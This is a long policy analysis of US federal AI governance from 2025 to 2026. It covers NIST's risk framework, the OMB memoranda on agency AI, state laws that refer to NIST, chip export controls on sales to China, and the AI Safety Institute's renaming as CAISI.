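Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who had worked on AI policy in Biden's White House, told the IAPP that the revocation would encourage companies to pause safety measures and perhaps resist working with safety institutes around the world. He said the country was now testing the technology industry's long-standing claim that it could adopt good practices voluntarily. Scale AI, at least, was still willing to work with the American institute, and the two announced their research agreement the following month.

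Critics could also point to wasted work, mostly on tasks that were unfinished or would have to be repeated. BIS and Commerce had drafted rules and collected public comments on them for nothing, and agencies that had just planned how to follow OMB's memoranda would have to adapt to new ones. Agencies had also completed more than a hundred tasks in their 15 months of work on the order, and Shaundra Watson of the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, expected finished reports and recommendations to stay in place unless agencies replaced them.

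### How much of it Trump had already ordered

Cameron Kerry of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told the IAPP that "a lot of the broad strokes" of Biden's order resembled Trump's first-term orders on AI. Mehra, by contrast, called Trump's orders "measured" and Biden's "expansive and interventionist". A comparison of the main parts gives each of them some support:

- **The government's own AI.** This is the closest match. Biden kept the principles and inventories from Trump's 2020 order and added mandatory safeguards.
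- **Research.** The research resource pilot was a larger effort with a similar aim to Trump's 2019 instruction on supercomputer time.
- **Technical standards.** Both presidents gave NIST the work, though Trump asked for a plan and Biden for guidance on testing models for dangerous abilities.
- **Foreign cloud customers.** Biden extended Trump's January 2021 order, which was about hackers renting American servers, to the training of AI models.
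- **Private developers.** Neither of Trump's AI orders required a company to report anything about its models.

Kerry is right about most of the order's tasks, which were instructions to agencies about research, guidance and their own use of AI. But the reporting requirement was the part that placed a direct duty on AI developers, and Trump had ordered nothing like it.

Resemblance to Trump's first-term policies did not reliably predict what survived. The cloud rules had a clear precedent in his own order but stalled because they were unfinished regulations when he returned to office. The safety institute stayed open even though it had no precedent in his first term.

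## Risk-management frameworks since 2025

Federal policy on managing AI risks takes two main forms: NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which is voluntary, and OMB's memoranda, which bind federal agencies. Both outlasted Biden's AI order, but Trump's officials have since rewritten the memoranda and started to rewrite the framework.

### The framework and its four functions

In NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), the agency divided the work of managing risk into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Suppose a federal agency wants software to screen applications for disability benefits:

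- To govern, the agency decides who is responsible for the software and who can switch it off.
- To map, it works out what the software is for, whom it affects and how it could go wrong, for example by rejecting people whose medical records are incomplete.
- To measure, it tests how often the software makes such mistakes and whether some groups suffer more of them.
- To manage, it decides which problems matter most, then fixes them, adds human checks or drops the software.

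Governing covers the whole organisation, while the other three functions can be repeated for each system. NIST divided the functions into smaller actions, but its *AI RMF Core* (2023) stresses that these are not a checklist. Two organisations can therefore both follow the framework and do quite different things.

NIST adapts the framework to particular technologies and industries in companion documents called profiles. It published its generative AI profile on 26 July 2024, 270 days after Biden signed the order that required it. The profile covers 12 risks, including help with making weapons, false statements that a model presents as fact, harmful bias and environmental damage.

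Trump could not repeal the framework by revoking Biden's order because Congress requires it. Under § 278h–1 of the U.S. Code, NIST must develop a voluntary framework and "periodically update" it, with no end date. But no statute requires the generative AI profile, so NIST could withdraw it at any time.

### What the White House told NIST to remove

In the AI Action Plan of July 2025, Trump's officials told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework. They argued that AI systems should pursue objective truth and that the government should not use them for social engineering.

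The framework has fewer such passages than the instruction suggests. The 2023 text recommends that organisations prioritise workforce diversity and record the environmental impact of training models. But misinformation comes up mainly in the generative AI profile, which the plan does not mention.

The statute also limits what NIST can cut. Congress told NIST to define "fairness, bias, ethics" and other aspects of trustworthy AI, so the agency can delete a line about diverse hiring but cannot drop the subject of bias altogether. Congress did not say what the definitions should be, which still leaves NIST a lot of freedom.

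NIST took more than 16 months to produce a draft of version 2.0, which it released for public comment on 9 December 2026 (NIST, 2026). The draft keeps the same four functions but replaces "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in the title. Until NIST finishes version 2.0, the January 2023 text remains current, including the passages the White House wanted removed.

In the meantime NIST had worked mostly on security:

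- In December 2025 it published a preliminary draft on managing AI-related cybersecurity risks, according to Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*.
- In April 2026 it released a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems, which it announced on the web page for NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*.
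- In early November it published a report on handling AI incidents, based on a May workshop with more than 400 participants. It said in NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) that a federal directive had prompted the work, and linked to the Action Plan.
- A week later NIST (2026) issued a draft catalogue of attacks on AI systems, with a focus on agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own.

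Only the incident report was final. None of the four was mainly about bias or misinformation, so the White House's priorities had changed NIST's work before the agency revised the framework.

### Two memoranda on the government's own AI

OMB's memoranda changed much faster. Biden's OMB director, Shalanda Young (2024), had issued M-24-10, the memorandum on using AI, in March 2024. Young wrote it so that if a court blocked one requirement, the others would stay in force, but a new OMB director could still replace the whole memorandum.

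The replacement, M-25-21, came out on 3 April 2025, ten days after Trump's deadline. In OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), agencies got a new main goal, which was to adopt AI faster. But they also had to keep "strong safeguards for civil rights, civil liberties, and privacy", and much of the old structure remained:

| Subject | M-24-10 (March 2024) | M-25-21 (April 2025) |
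|---|---|---|
| Risky uses | Two categories, "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" | One category, "high-impact" |
| Minimum practices | Nine for all risky uses, plus six for those affecting rights | Seven for all high-impact uses |
| Deadline for the practices | 1 December 2024 | 3 April 2026 |
| If a system falls short | Stop using it, unless it has a waiver or extension | Stop using it until it complies, unless it has a waiver |
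| Waivers | The agency's chief AI officer may grant one, with written reasons | The same |
| Pilot projects | No general exemption | Exempt if small, short and approved by the chief AI officer |
| Chief AI officer's minimum grade in smaller agencies | GS-15 on the civil service pay scale | GS-14, one grade lower |
| National security systems | Not covered | Not covered |

The law firm Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies* lists waivers among the main differences from the Biden policy, but chief AI officers could grant them under that policy too. In both versions, the officer had to find that following a rule would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would seriously obstruct critical work. The new exemption for pilots is a more important way around the safeguards, because it lets an agency run a system on real people without the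 full set of checks.

The new deadline also gave agencies another 16 months. Under Biden's memorandum, OMB could extend the December 2024 deadline by up to a year for a particular system. A system with a full extension never had to meet the memorandum's requirements, because OMB cancelled them in April 2025.

The law required some of the continuity. The AI in Government Act requires OMB to have a memorandum on AI and agencies to publish plans for following it every two years until 2036. OMB also cited the act when it told agencies to guard against unlawful discrimination. Trump's officials had more freedom over individual safeguards and made their largest cuts there.

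### A benefits tool under both memoranda

Suppose the agency using the disability software rejects most of the applications that the software scores badly. Biden's OMB presumed that a tool for deciding who gets government benefits was rights-impacting. Trump's OMB treats it as high-impact. According to a summary by the lobbying firm ML Strategies, that category includes decisions about access to housing, insurance, credit, jobs and other programmes.

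| Check | Under M-24-10 | Under M-25-21 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess the likely effects before use | Required | Required, including effects on privacy and civil rights | Kept |
| Test the tool before use | "Real-world" testing | "Pre-deployment" testing | Kept, renamed |
| Have someone independent review it | A separate requirement | Part of the approval process | Kept, moved |
| Monitor it, train staff and keep humans in charge | Required | Required | Kept |
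| Let a rejected applicant appeal to a person | Required | Required | Kept |
| Consult the public | Affected communities and the public | Users of the tool and the public | Kept, less specific |
| Look for unequal treatment of groups and correct it | Required before and during use | No separate requirement; civil rights are part of the assessment | Weakened |
| Tell rejected applicants that the agency used AI | Required | No such requirement | Gone |
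| Let applicants choose a human instead | Required where practicable | No such requirement | Gone |

Most of the checks that help an agency find out whether its software works remain, but the two that were removed served applicants. Rejected applicants can still appeal, but they may not know that software scored their applications, so they may not think to question the scores.

Both memoranda also leave room for an agency to avoid the safeguards, which apply only when the software's output is a "principal basis" for a decision. If the tool only sorts applications into piles and a caseworker makes each decision, the agency can argue that the principal basis is the caseworker's judgement. That argument is weak if the caseworker has three minutes per file and nearly always agrees with the software, but the agency itself first determines whether the safeguards apply.

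Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* emphasised how much the two administrations' policies had in common. This is fair for the officers, inventories and assessments, but less true for the people the AI systems affect. The Federation of American Scientists' *Emerging Technology* also found similar elements in the two memoranda, but described Trump's as more flexible and more dependent on each agency's choices.

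### Buying AI, and the order on ideological bias

On the same day, OMB replaced Biden's memorandum on buying AI, M-24-18, with M-25-22. Both included rules meant to stop agencies from depending on one supplier and to keep government data out of companies' hands. M-25-22 added a strong preference for American products and cut some of M-24-18's requirements.

M-25-22 requires agencies to bring together legal, technical, privacy and civil liberties staff when planning a purchase. This was mostly continuity too, since Biden's memorandum had already told agencies to involve these kinds of officials, although Biometric Update's *Trump administration announces overhaul of federal AI policy* called it a "key innovation".

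In the memorandum on using AI, OMB also recommended that contracts stop suppliers from training commercial products on government data without permission. It advised agencies to check that suppliers had not trained their models on the test questions.

Officials justified both changes on grounds of speed. Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, blamed slow adoption on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes" in a statement from the White House (2025). Yet agencies' reported uses of AI had risen sharply in the last year of Biden's rules.

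Trump then added a requirement that had no counterpart under Biden. On 23 July 2025, the day he released the Action Plan, he signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It sets two principles for the large language models, the technology behind chatbots, that agencies buy. A model's answers must be truthful and indicate uncertainty when the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. The model must also be ideologically neutral, so developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into its answers unless the user asks for them or can easily see them. Trump's examples included a model that had changed the race or sex of historical figures in pictures.

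In December 2025, OMB issued memorandum M-26-04 on how to apply the order. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. New contracts for language models must include the two principles, and agencies should add them to existing contracts where practicable. Suppliers must provide basic documents, such as their acceptable use policy and a description of the model, and give users a way to report answers that violate the principles. OMB told agencies to avoid demanding secrets such as model weights.

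Supporters can reasonably say that a government may choose what it buys, and that a tool for public servants should not push a political line. But neutrality is hard to judge. Trump's order calls for neutral models, yet it takes a side on a disputed subject by naming diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma. The order has officials judge what a model should produce, as did the Biden-era safeguards on government AI that Republicans had objected to. It does so through contract terms, so a supplier can lose business as a result.

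OMB's approach is milder than the order's title suggests. A company can largely comply by disclosing how it built and instructed its model, and does not have to prove that every answer is neutral. If a later president revoked the order, the terms it led to would stay in signed contracts until the agency and the company changed them or the contracts expired.

### What agencies had done by 2026

There is better evidence of agencies' compliance with paperwork requirements than with safeguards. Stanford HAI's figures on agencies' plans relate to Biden's memorandum. Trump's memorandum required agencies to name or keep a chief AI officer by June 2025 and large agencies to publish an AI strategy by the end of September 2025. Many published their strategies that autumn.

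Agencies published their 2025 AI inventories in early 2026. The Office of Management and Budget told them in its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) to list every high-impact use individually, even where they could report other uses more simply. This lets outsiders see which high-impact uses each agency has disclosed.

But the inventories came out before the April 2026 deadline for the minimum practices, so they cannot show whether agencies met it. They also rely on each agency's own classification. If the disability agency decided that its caseworkers made the real decisions, its software would not be listed as high-impact, and readers could not tell whether that classification was right.

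### State laws that rely on the framework

NIST cannot make a company follow the AI RMF, but a state can give companies a legal reason to. In *Incentives or Obligations?*, Rafal Fryc of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, wrote that legislators increasingly refer to existing voluntary frameworks to avoid writing detailed technical rules into statutes.

Colorado made the most ambitious attempt. Its 2024 AI Act required organisations to use "reasonable care" when AI helped them make important decisions about people, such as whom to hire. They could show that care by running a risk programme consistent with the AI RMF, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), or with a comparable framework, such as the international standard ISO 42001.

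Colorado's AI law never took effect. Legislators postponed it to 30 June 2026, then voted in May to replace it, by 57 to 6 in the House and 34 to 1 in the Senate, according to the legal news site LawFuel. The governor signed the new law on 14 May. It dropped the mandatory risk programmes and annual impact assessments, which *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law* (Marmor, Serafino and Sisto, 2026) counted among the old law's most burdensome requirements. Companies will instead have to tell consumers more about automated decisions and give them certain rights.

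Colorado's new law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI could delay it. The original act rewarded companies for following a federal framework. The federal government nevertheless joined xAI's lawsuit against it, according to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*.

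The Texas law took effect on 1 January 2026 and bans a short list of practices, including developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. A company can defend itself if it found the violation through an internal review and otherwise substantially complied with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework. The legislature's next regular session is in January 2027. A narrower Montana law from 2025 requires operators of critical infrastructure controlled by AI to consider the AI RMF or a similar standard when they write a risk policy.

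State laws that refer to NIST's framework give it some protection. Companies that have built their compliance programmes around the text have a reason to object if officials try to withdraw it, as do states that would have to find a substitute. However, this protection depends on states keeping the reference in their laws, and Colorado removed its reference before any company had used it in court.

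The references also give NIST's editors influence that Congress never gave them. Texas refers to the "most recent version" of the profile, and Colorado's old law had similar wording for the framework. If NIST cut the profile's advice on harmful bias, a company in Texas could do less about bias and still have its defence, even though Texas legislators had not voted on the change. For this reason, some state courts are wary of laws that adopt future versions of an outside document.

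This influence works better for weakening the standard than for strengthening it. Companies could simply follow an easier version of the profile, but if NIST made it more demanding, they could switch to another recognised framework such as ISO 42001. A state that wanted NIST's technical work without its later political edits could name a dated version, such as the profile of July 2024. The state would then have to update the reference itself to keep up with a technology that changes much faster than most legislatures do.

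## Chip export controls since January 2025

Unlike NIST's voluntary framework, the chip export controls are legally binding, and shipping an advanced AI chip to China without a licence is a crime. The controls stayed in force when Trump revoked Biden's AI order because they did not depend on it. Biden's officials had introduced them in October 2022, a year before the order, under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which Trump had signed in his first term.

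### The act behind the controls

The act lets the president regulate exports for national security and foreign policy reasons, mainly through the Department of Commerce. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps the list of controlled items and investigates violations. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, describes these roles in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). Congress left officials to decide how fast a chip must be before it needs a licence and which countries may buy it.

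Congress also exempted these decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, so BIS can issue a binding rule without proposing it first. The exemption also rules out lawsuits under that act, like the one that overturned the repeal of the airbag rule in 1983. A company can still argue that BIS violated the Constitution or exceeded its powers, but it cannot win just because officials explained a change badly.

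BIS can sometimes impose a licence requirement without publishing a rule, by sending a named company an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a particular export now needs a licence. It used one in June 2026 to restrict foreign access to an Anthropic model.

### The Diffusion Rule

BIS published the Diffusion Rule on 15 January 2025, five days before Biden left office. Earlier controls had applied to China and a few dozen other countries, but Chinese companies could get around them by smuggling chips through third countries or renting computing power there. Biden's officials wanted to keep most AI data centres in the United States and allied countries, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. They extended the licence requirement to the whole world and sorted countries into three tiers:

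- Eighteen close allies, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could buy chips with few limits.
- China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy almost none.
- Every other country, including India, Poland and Switzerland, had a cap equal to about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips from 2025 to 2027. Data centre companies that met security standards could get separate allowances. Buyers of up to about 1,700 chips a year did not need a licence, and their orders did not count towards the cap.

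The rule also included the first export control on model weights. Developers would need a licence to export the weights of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in Biden's AI order. Weights that were already public were exempt.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. On 13 May, Commerce announced in a press release that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it with a simpler one. Officials called the original "overly complex, overly bureaucratic".

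Commerce did not formally repeal the Diffusion Rule then. It wrote on its website that it had "announced" a rescission, but in the PDF version it wrote that it had "initiated" one. BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrew it about two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). In the meantime, the Diffusion Rule stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations.

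Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO whether the press release was itself a rule that Commerce had to report to Congress. In May 2026, GAO concluded that Commerce should have reported its decision to stop enforcing the export rule because that decision was final, unlike the planned repeal. Commerce had argued that it was only telling the public how it would use its discretion. A report would have let Congress use its fast-track procedure to overturn the decision, though Trump could have vetoed the resolution.

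BIS formally repealed the rule on 19 November 2026, eighteen months after announcing the repeal, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The law did not cause the delay, since BIS made the repeal effective on publication and asked for comments afterwards, which it could have done in May 2025.

BIS kept some parts of the rule, including an exception for chip manufacturing, but removed the control on model weights (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). It gave up this existing control on frontier models five months after restricting one such model by private letter.

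### How BIS scores a chip

BIS mainly compares chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, BIS uses the highest result.

Chips work faster on shorter numbers. An H200 does about twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. Multiplying by the bit length cancels this out, so a manufacturer cannot make a chip look weaker by choosing a convenient length:

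| Nvidia chip | Trillions of operations a second, 16-bit | Calculation | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 148 | 148 × 16 | About 2,400 |
| H200 | 989 | 989 × 16 | About 15,800 |
| B200 (Blackwell generation) | 2,250 | 2,250 × 16 | About 36,000 |

Since October 2023, any data centre chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more has needed a licence for export to China, and chips with lower scores can need one if they pack enough performance into a small area. Nvidia designed the H20 for China to stay below these limits. Its TPP is 2,368, and the next band of controls starts at 2,400.

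But TPP does not measure how quickly a chip can move data in and out of memory, which often limits how fast it can run a trained model. The H20 does this faster than the much more powerful H100, so it is good for running large models even though it is poor for training them.

### Sales to China, from the H20 to the H200

In April 2025, BIS told Nvidia privately that it now needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, because of the chip's fast memory and connections. Nvidia expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on unsold stock and cancelled orders. Three months later, after lobbying by Nvidia, the administration assured the company that it would get licences to sell the same chip, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

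In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from these sales. Trump said he had asked for 20%. The legal basis was doubtful, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the Export Control Reform Act forbids fees for considering a licence application. Nvidia told investors that month that the government had not put the arrangement into a regulation. Few sales followed, because Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20.

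Trump went much further on 8 December 2025, when he announced on social media that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China and that the government would take a 25% cut of the sales. By BIS's measure, the H200 is nearly seven times as powerful as the H20.

Five weeks later, BIS carried out the decision in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Officials had until then presumed that they would refuse licences for such chips. They would now judge each application individually if the chip had a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 qualifies and Blackwell chips do not. According to the text in the Federal Register, applicants also had to meet several conditions:

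- The exports could not delay orders from American customers or use factory capacity needed for them.
- Shipments of a product to China and Macau could not exceed half the volume sold for use in the United States.
- The buyer had to screen its own customers, so that banned companies could not use the chips remotely.

Each shipment also had to pass through the United States for testing. Because the chips are made in Taiwan, this let the government collect its 25% as an import tariff, which is easier to defend legally than a share of export revenue.

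BIS approved licences to export 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips to China, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that companies had requested, according to records a House committee released in November 2026 (Inquisitr, *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China*, 2026). Tencent and its subsidiaries could buy 150,000 and Alibaba 75,000. If all the chips were H200s, their combined TPP would be nearly 14 billion, about 18 times what the Diffusion Rule would have let India import over three years under its national cap. This comparison is rough because some of the AMD chips may be slower.

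BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress in July 2026 that there had been only "minimal exports" of the H200 to China, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Three people told The Information that Kessler had pressed staff to approve sales faster (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*), so American reluctance was probably not the main reason for the low numbers. China had its own import licences, and in August it let in a limited number of H200s for ByteDance and Tencent (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Each company had to keep most of its American allowance outside the mainland.

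### The dispute over overseas subsidiaries

Leaving the Diffusion Rule on the books without enforcing it caused a problem in 2026. Since November 2023, Chinese companies had needed a licence for advanced chips even if they bought them through a subsidiary in another country, such as Malaysia. The Diffusion Rule required a licence for every country, so Biden's officials deleted the separate provision on subsidiaries and relied on the worldwide requirement to cover them. Trump's officials then announced that they would not enforce the worldwide requirement.

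Some companies concluded that Chinese subsidiaries abroad could now buy even Blackwell chips without a licence. Chris McGuire, who worked on chip policy in the Biden administration, told Schneider (2026) in *Emergency Pod* that companies had been describing this as a legal route. BIS responded on 31 May 2026 with *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). BIS explained that these subsidiaries still needed a licence because that requirement predated the Diffusion Rule, so the promise not to enforce the rule had never covered it.

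Trump's officials disputed that there had ever been a gap, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). The text of the regulations favored their position, because it still included the worldwide requirement, which covered these sales. But the text didn't show which part of that requirement BIS meant to enforce. Exporters had to know that one part dated from 2023 and the rest from 2025, and BIS took a year to say that the difference in dates mattered.

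Nobody outside the companies knows how many chips they sold this way, because a company that thinks it needs no licence does not apply for one. BIS also told legitimate data centre operators that they could, until further notice, keep using chips they already had.

McGuire pointed to a second gap the guidance left open. A separate rule from January 2025 requires chip factories to check that designs from unfamiliar customers are not for restricted AI chips. He said BIS was not enforcing this rule, so a Chinese company could use a front company in Malaysia to order chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. BIS tightened those checks in November.

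### The position in December 2026

BIS's November rule also dealt with Chinese companies that rent American chips in other countries. BIS had said in 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), data centres could therefore serve Chinese customers remotely with chips those customers could not buy.

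Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide a Chinese company with a combined total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12 million. That is about 760 H200 or 330 B200 chips, far too few to train a frontier model quickly. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Systems that recommend products or videos are exempt.

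Sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence now, because BIS considers the risk of smuggling there too high. Companies headquartered in America are exempt if the exporter files reports. Trump's officials had criticised Biden for requiring licences for countries other than China. They have now returned to that policy, but for five countries instead of most of the world.

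The day after BIS released the rule, Nvidia's acting chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company would stop selling H200s to China. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reported that Jensen Huang had stepped down as chief executive the week before, amid a scandal involving a company under investigation for smuggling Nvidia chips. Gioino's *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (2026) reported that Huang later acknowledged to Congress that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China.

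Nvidia ended these sales, but the government still allows them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that sales of older Nvidia chips to China needed no further restrictions (ABC News, *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports*, 2026). BIS can still approve H200 licences case by case, and Nvidia could resume the sales.

Congress may soon write part of this policy into law. Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reports that by early December congressional leaders had agreed to add three export bills to the annual defence bill, including a ban on selling Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The ban would leave decisions on the H200 to BIS. On 9 December the bills were still moving through Congress, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang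 hearing* (2026).

### Does selling keep a customer or help a rival?

Supporters of chip sales to China argue that Chinese developers who use Nvidia chips also build their software around Nvidia's tools. Without American chips, they argue, these developers would buy from Chinese companies such as Huawei, which would use the money to improve their chips and compete with Nvidia abroad. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in April 2026 that "to concede that market" would be a disservice to the country. Officials could add that the H200 is a generation behind Nvidia's best chips.

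Opponents reply that China is short of computing power, so each chip helps its companies train and run better models, some of which its military could use. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, said in the committee's statement *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that America's most advanced chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy." McGuire argued in his interview with Schneider that regulating frontier AI well at home is difficult and can slow American companies down, so the government needs a large lead over China to have time to do it carefully.

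The two sides disagree most about whether China would stay dependent on American chips if it could buy them. Evidence from 2026 suggests it would not. China turned away most H200 deliveries, and the Georgetown researcher Jacob Feldgoise told Technopolis News that Beijing preferred to build demand for its own chip industry. This weakens the main argument for selling, because American policy cannot keep Chinese companies buying American chips if their government wants them to stop.

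China's refusals also mean the H200 decision probably gave China little in practice. Smuggling and overseas data centres may have mattered more. Technopolis News reported that every leading Chinese model showed signs of training on Blackwell chips, which the United States had never approved for sale to China. Dan Fisher-Owens, an export lawyer, thought some of this training might have happened outside China.

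The argument for spreading American technology is stronger outside China because most other governments are not trying to replace Nvidia. In July 2025, Trump ordered Commerce to set up the American AI Exports Program (White House, *Executive Order on Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, 2025). Groups of companies propose packages of chips, data systems, models, security measures and applications for particular countries. Commerce picks priority packages, which can get federal loans, loan guarantees and political risk insurance.

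Each package must still comply with export controls, so the same department promotes and restricts sales of the same chips. The November rule's exemption for American companies makes it easier to do both. An American cloud company can build a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, but a Malaysian company that wants to run its own needs one. This keeps Malaysia on American technology, though Malaysian officials might reasonably resent the unequal terms.

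### Policy by discretion

One advantage of wide discretion is speed. BIS made the November rule public on a Monday, and it took effect that Thursday. By then, Biden's proposal to make cloud companies report foreign customers, which dealt with a similar problem under a different law, was still not final after nearly three years.

But officials can reverse a decision as fast as they make one, and most of the reversals since May 2025 undid decisions made under the same president. Officials restricted the H20 in April 2025 and released it within about three months. That December they cleared the far more powerful H200 for China. None of this required a new statute, a public hearing or a finding that the earlier decision had been wrong.

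Trade talks with China also shaped the controls. In September 2025, BIS extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to businesses that those companies mostly own. Six weeks later, it suspended the change for a year as part of a trade truce. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) has since prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027. A control that officials can easily suspend is useful in a negotiation, but exporters and foreign governments cannot rely on it when they plan.

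Discretion over export controls also moved between departments. The Export Control Reform Act makes Commerce the main agency for them, yet BIS (2026) took the unusual step of saying in a press release that its own November rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council.

Since the controls began in October 2022, neither Biden nor Trump has approved sales of Nvidia's most powerful data centre chips to China, though both have allowed sales of weaker ones. The act does not require that limit, and until Congress passes the defence bill, BIS could license a Blackwell chip for China as quickly as it licensed the H200.

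## The AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI, February 2025 to March 2026

The Commerce Secretary had even more freedom over the AI Safety Institute than over chip exports, because no statute required the institute to exist. Secretary Howard Lutnick kept it and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, although reporters had expected in February that the Trump administration would gut it. CAISI still tested American models for dangerous abilities, but it dropped bias and misinformation from its research and began publishing assessments of Chinese models.

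### The closure that reporters expected

Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's director, announced her departure in early February 2025. NIST's director had left at the start of the year. According to Axios (2025), the institute's staff were not invited to the international AI summit in Paris, where Vice President J. D. Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety".

On 19 February, news broke that NIST was preparing to fire probationary employees, who are typically in their first year. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025) put the number at up to about 500 but said officials had not made a final decision. Most of the institute's staff were on probation because it was so new. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) described the institute as "gutted", and Meyer (2025), in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency*,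 called it "effectively done for".

Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, told Meyer that the savings would be trivial and that the country would lose its "eyes and ears" for nuclear and biological risks from AI. Lutnick may not have wanted the cuts. At his confirmation hearing three weeks earlier, he had praised NIST's AI scientists and called for "light-touch" standards like those in cybersecurity.

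NIST fired far fewer people than planned. Biometric Update's *As Trump's AI deregulation, job cuts sink in, industry gets spooked* reported a planned total of 497, including 74 postdoctoral researchers. On 3 March, NIST fired 73 probationary employees, none of them technical staff, according to Axios (2025). Of these, 42 worked in the offices that run the government's semiconductor subsidies under the CHIPS Act. A dismissed employee quoted in Nextgov's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees* (2025) said two-thirds of the CHIPS staff were lost, so the cuts mainly affected the chip programme rather than AI testing.

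Many more people left NIST by choice. In *NIST Budget Update*, Szakal (2025) told the agency's advisory committee that it had about 420 fewer employees by May 2025. That figure is about 12% of the roughly 3,400 people who worked there in February, and it includes dismissals as well as resignations, early retirements and buyouts. NIST as a whole lost nearly as many people as the early reports had predicted, but Szakal did not say how many of them worked at the institute.

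In March, NIST also sent a new research agreement to members of the institute's consortium of outside companies and universities. The old version encouraged them to find and fix discrimination by gender, race, age or wealth. According to B&T, an Australian trade magazine summarising a report in Wired, the new one removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills NIST expected of members. It asked them to reduce "ideological biases" instead, and dropped a reference to tools for tracking misinformation. Four months later, the AI Action Plan told NIST to make similar cuts to the AI RMF.

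### The old mission and the new one

Lutnick announced the new name on 3 June and kept the institute inside NIST. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". That description fits the institute poorly, because its guidance was voluntary and it could not block a model's release.

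The statement's tasks were closer to the institute's existing work than Lutnick's complaint suggests. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) described the institute's earlier job as understanding AI risks and advising on how to reduce them. The 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic covered research on both "capabilities and safety risks", according to ANSI (2024), a private body that coordinates American standards.

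| Part of the mission | AI Safety Institute, from 2023 | CAISI, from June 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing models | Voluntary access before and after release | Voluntary agreements with developers | Kept |
| Main risks | Public safety and national security | "Demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons | Narrowed |
| Guidance | Voluntary advice on reducing risks | Voluntary standards and advice, mainly on security | Kept, narrowed |
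| Bias and misinformation | Part of the consortium's research | Not mentioned | Dropped |
| Foreign models | Published tests only of American models | Assess rivals' models for ability, security flaws, backdoors and foreign influence | Added |
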